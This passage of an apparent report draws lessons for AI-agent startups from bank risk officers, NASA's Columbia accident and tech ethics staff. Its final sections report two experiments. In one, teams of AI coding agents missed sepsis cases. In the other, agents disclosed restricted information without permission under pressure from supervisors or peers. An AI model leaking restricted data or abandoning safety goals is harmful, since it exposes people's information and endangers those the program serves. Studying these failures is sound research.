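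The summary also gives the example of JP Morgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002. Its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between then and 2008. This is weak evidence on its own, because the whole market for credit derivatives was booming. The comparison across 157 banks is stronger evidence, though a bank might have appointed a risk officer because it already planned to buy more derivatives.

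Pernell and colleagues suggest two explanations. Risk managers lost influence during the 1990s boom and regained it by promising to increase profits for a given amount of risk, so many already favoured derivatives when they became executives. Their appointment may also have made other managers less careful, since someone senior was now handling risk. An engineer at a startup might likewise run a riskier experiment because the company has just hired a head of safety.

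### How both findings can be true

Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with strong risk departments to banks with weak ones. They defined a chief risk officer so broadly that every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Pernell and colleagues compared banks that had a chief risk officer with banks that didn't, so both results could be true of the same banks.

Suppose every bank would lose 20% in a crash without a chief risk officer, and 40 banks appoint one. Ten of them give the officer real power and lose only 12%. The other 30 give the officer little more than a title, their traders relax, and they lose 26%. On average the 40 banks lose 22.5%, more than the 20% they would have lost had they appointed nobody. But the banks with a powerful officer still lose far less than those with a weak one.

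How the officer sees the job also matters. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of chief risk officers, found that some wanted to influence big decisions as experts, while others wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance. An officer in either role could restrain a bank or help it to take more risk. Pernell points out that many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble. She suspects that the Canadian officers had different aims, or that chief executives and investors controlled them better.

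A US law later offered a better test of whether the appointment itself reduces risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

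Neither comparison showed that a risk committee made banks safer. The first gave weak evidence that a chief risk officer made them riskier, and the second showed no effect. Banks' risk fell considerably after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons. Banks also wrote about risk more, using the word an average of 170 times in their annual reports for 2005 and 322 times in those for 2015.

The study covers only risk officers that banks appointed because the law required them to. A bank that wanted a strong risk officer would probably have hired one before 2010, so the banks that the law forced to act may have given the new officer little power. The results come from a preliminary paper, and the same four economists published a journal article on the subject, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, in 2024.

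This weakens the case for laws that only require AI developers to name someone, and it supports the Illinois approach of auditing whether safety staff have any power.

At banks, as at agent startups, the people taking the risks are often the ones bringing in the money, but the two are otherwise very different. A bank's risk officer can point to a loss in dollars and warn colleagues that a regulator will notice. A startup's head of safety often can do neither and depends even more on the founders' support.

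### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation had struck the left wing during launch and damaged its heat protection. Engineers who worried about the damage asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers never obtained them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that managers had reversed the burden of proof by expecting engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring someone to show that it was safe. The engineers couldn't show that it was unsafe without the pictures. Safety staff were present when managers discussed the foam but said little.

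The Board blamed this partly on how safety work was funded. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety organisation, so the safety staff depended on people who were responsible for launching flights and meeting a budget. NASA had set up a safety office at its headquarters after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but that office didn't control the programme's safety staff.

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant a waiver, which allows the shuttle to fly without meeting one of them. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to directly control the programme's safety staff and pay for them from its own budget.

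NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to carry out independent tests and analysis. By early 2005, NASA had given its chief engineer authority over technical requirements. It later passed much of that authority to senior engineers and safety officers at its regional centres, whose funding is separate from that of the programmes they check.

It's hard to tell how much these changes helped. On the first flight after the Columbia accident, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank again, though it missed the shuttle. NASA flew 22 missions between the accident and the shuttle's retirement in 2011 without losing another crew. But the shuttle had been lost twice in its first 113 flights, and at that rate NASA would have had about a 68% chance of completing the next 22 safely without changing anything.

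Like an agent startup, the shuttle programme had no outside safety regulator and faced constant schedule pressure. But it was vastly bigger and slower, and it had a far clearer idea of what counted as failure. NASA also flew much the same design for decades, so its engineers could write detailed requirements. A startup that changes its agent every week would struggle to keep such requirements up to date.

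Even so, a small company could copy the waiver with little effort. In the earlier example of a startup that wanted to train its agent with internet access, the safety lead had to object and persuade the chief executive that the plan was dangerous. The startup could instead have a standing ban on live internet access during training that only the safety lead could waive, so that the head of research would have to make the case that the plan was safe.

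At a startup, the Board's point about money applies mainly to computing power, which an independent safety lead shouldn't have to request from the head of research.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about 25 people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development at technology companies. They are the closest comparison to safety staff at an AI startup, because they too worked on software, had no agreed measure of success and had few regulators to back them.

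The staff described companies whose published principles had little connection with what product teams did. They struggled to get attention for ethics before a launch because their companies rewarded teams for launching. They also struggled to prove their worth, because managers set goals in numbers and a harm that never happened is hard to count. Frequent reorganisations separated them from colleagues they had spent months winning over. As a result, people who raised a problem often put their careers at some risk, and the risk was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

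Some of this matches David Robinson's account of leaving OpenAI and the company's repeated reorganisations of its safety teams. But the study can't show how common these problems are, or whether the companies' products did more harm because of them. People with frustrating jobs may also be more willing to give an interview.

The problem with reorganisations probably applies least to a startup of 30, where a safety lead already knows everyone. Pressure to launch may be worse there, because a startup, unlike a large company, may not survive a late product.

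No similar study of safety staff at AI companies appears to have been published since. A researcher could do one fairly cheaply by asking the safety staff of 20 startups the same questions about what they had tried to stop and what happened next. The researcher would have to protect participants' identities carefully, since a startup with one safety employee could easily guess who had taken part.

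### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

Nobody can ask 200 startups to appoint a safety lead and another 200 to do without one, but such an experiment is easy to run with AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave teams made up of AI agents rather than employees the same software project many times and changed how each team handled safety.

In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 artificial patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

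No program could meet both goals. The budget was enough to treat only 14 of the 100 patients, so even a program that never treated a healthy person would have to miss half of the sepsis cases. The experiment tested which goal the agents would sacrifice. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

The baseline team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers compared this team with a single agent that wrote the whole program, and with teams that had some extra safety arrangement:

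- **Safety lead:** The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file.
- **Safety document:** The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program before dividing up the work, and gave them to every coder.

In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement gained over the baseline team, averaged over five Claude models.

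| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

On the sepsis task, appointing a lead brought the team back to about the level of a single agent. The document helped less, and using both helped most. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference, and even with both, the team still did worse than a single agent.

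The lead and the document seem to have worked in different ways. In the baseline teams, agents often tested only their own part, so they didn't discover that the finished program missed sepsis cases. When an agent did notice, it was less likely than an agent working alone to try to fix the problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and they have observed it in groups of people since the 1960s.

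Teams with a safety lead were more likely to test the whole program and repair it. These behaviours statistically account for 76% of the lead's benefit on the sepsis task, but only 6% of the document's. The document probably made each coder more cautious within its own part. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the total benefits. How they did so is less certain, because the researchers only observed which teams tested and repaired their programs.

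Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Giving one agent responsibility for safety worked better than giving it to all of them, at least among these agents.

The averages don't show how much the lead's effect varied between models. On the sepsis task, the lead added about 79 points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, and nothing for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 had less to gain, since its teams scored only about 5 points below a single agent, compared with about 59 points below for Mythos Preview's teams.

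A higher safety score also doesn't mean a better program. A program that treated all 100 patients would catch every case of sepsis, but it would use four times the budget. The safety lead mostly moved the team from one side of this trade-off to the other. If a single agent's choice was the right one, as the researchers assumed, the team moved in the right direction. All the models were Anthropic's, two of the researchers work there, and an Anthropic fellowship programme supported the study, so independent researchers should repeat it with other developers' models.

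The team of nine agents was about the size of a small startup's engineering group and, like many startups, had no regulator. Unlike startups, it had an exact measure of loss. The agents also had no careers to protect, no friendships with the other coders and no shares in the company. The lead could rewrite anyone's code without an argument, whereas a human safety lead who did so would face objections from colleagues.

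The experiment is most useful to a startup as advice about its product. For example, if a customer divides a project among several agents in Imbue's Sculptor, it would be sensible to make one agent responsible for testing the finished program.

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examined how an agent's surroundings affect its behaviour by testing six models on 210 office and software tasks under 16 sets of conditions. Some included a pushy supervisor, some included other agents that encouraged shortcuts, and some gave the agent memories that made it resentful or careless. Agents disclosed information without permission in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three.

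It is unclear why a third bad influence lowered the rate. The comparison with human workplaces is also weaker than it appears, because the pushy supervisor sometimes explicitly told the agent to hand over restricted material. Some of the increase may therefore be obedience to direct orders, which a startup could reduce by making its agent ask for approval from someone other than the user pressuring it.
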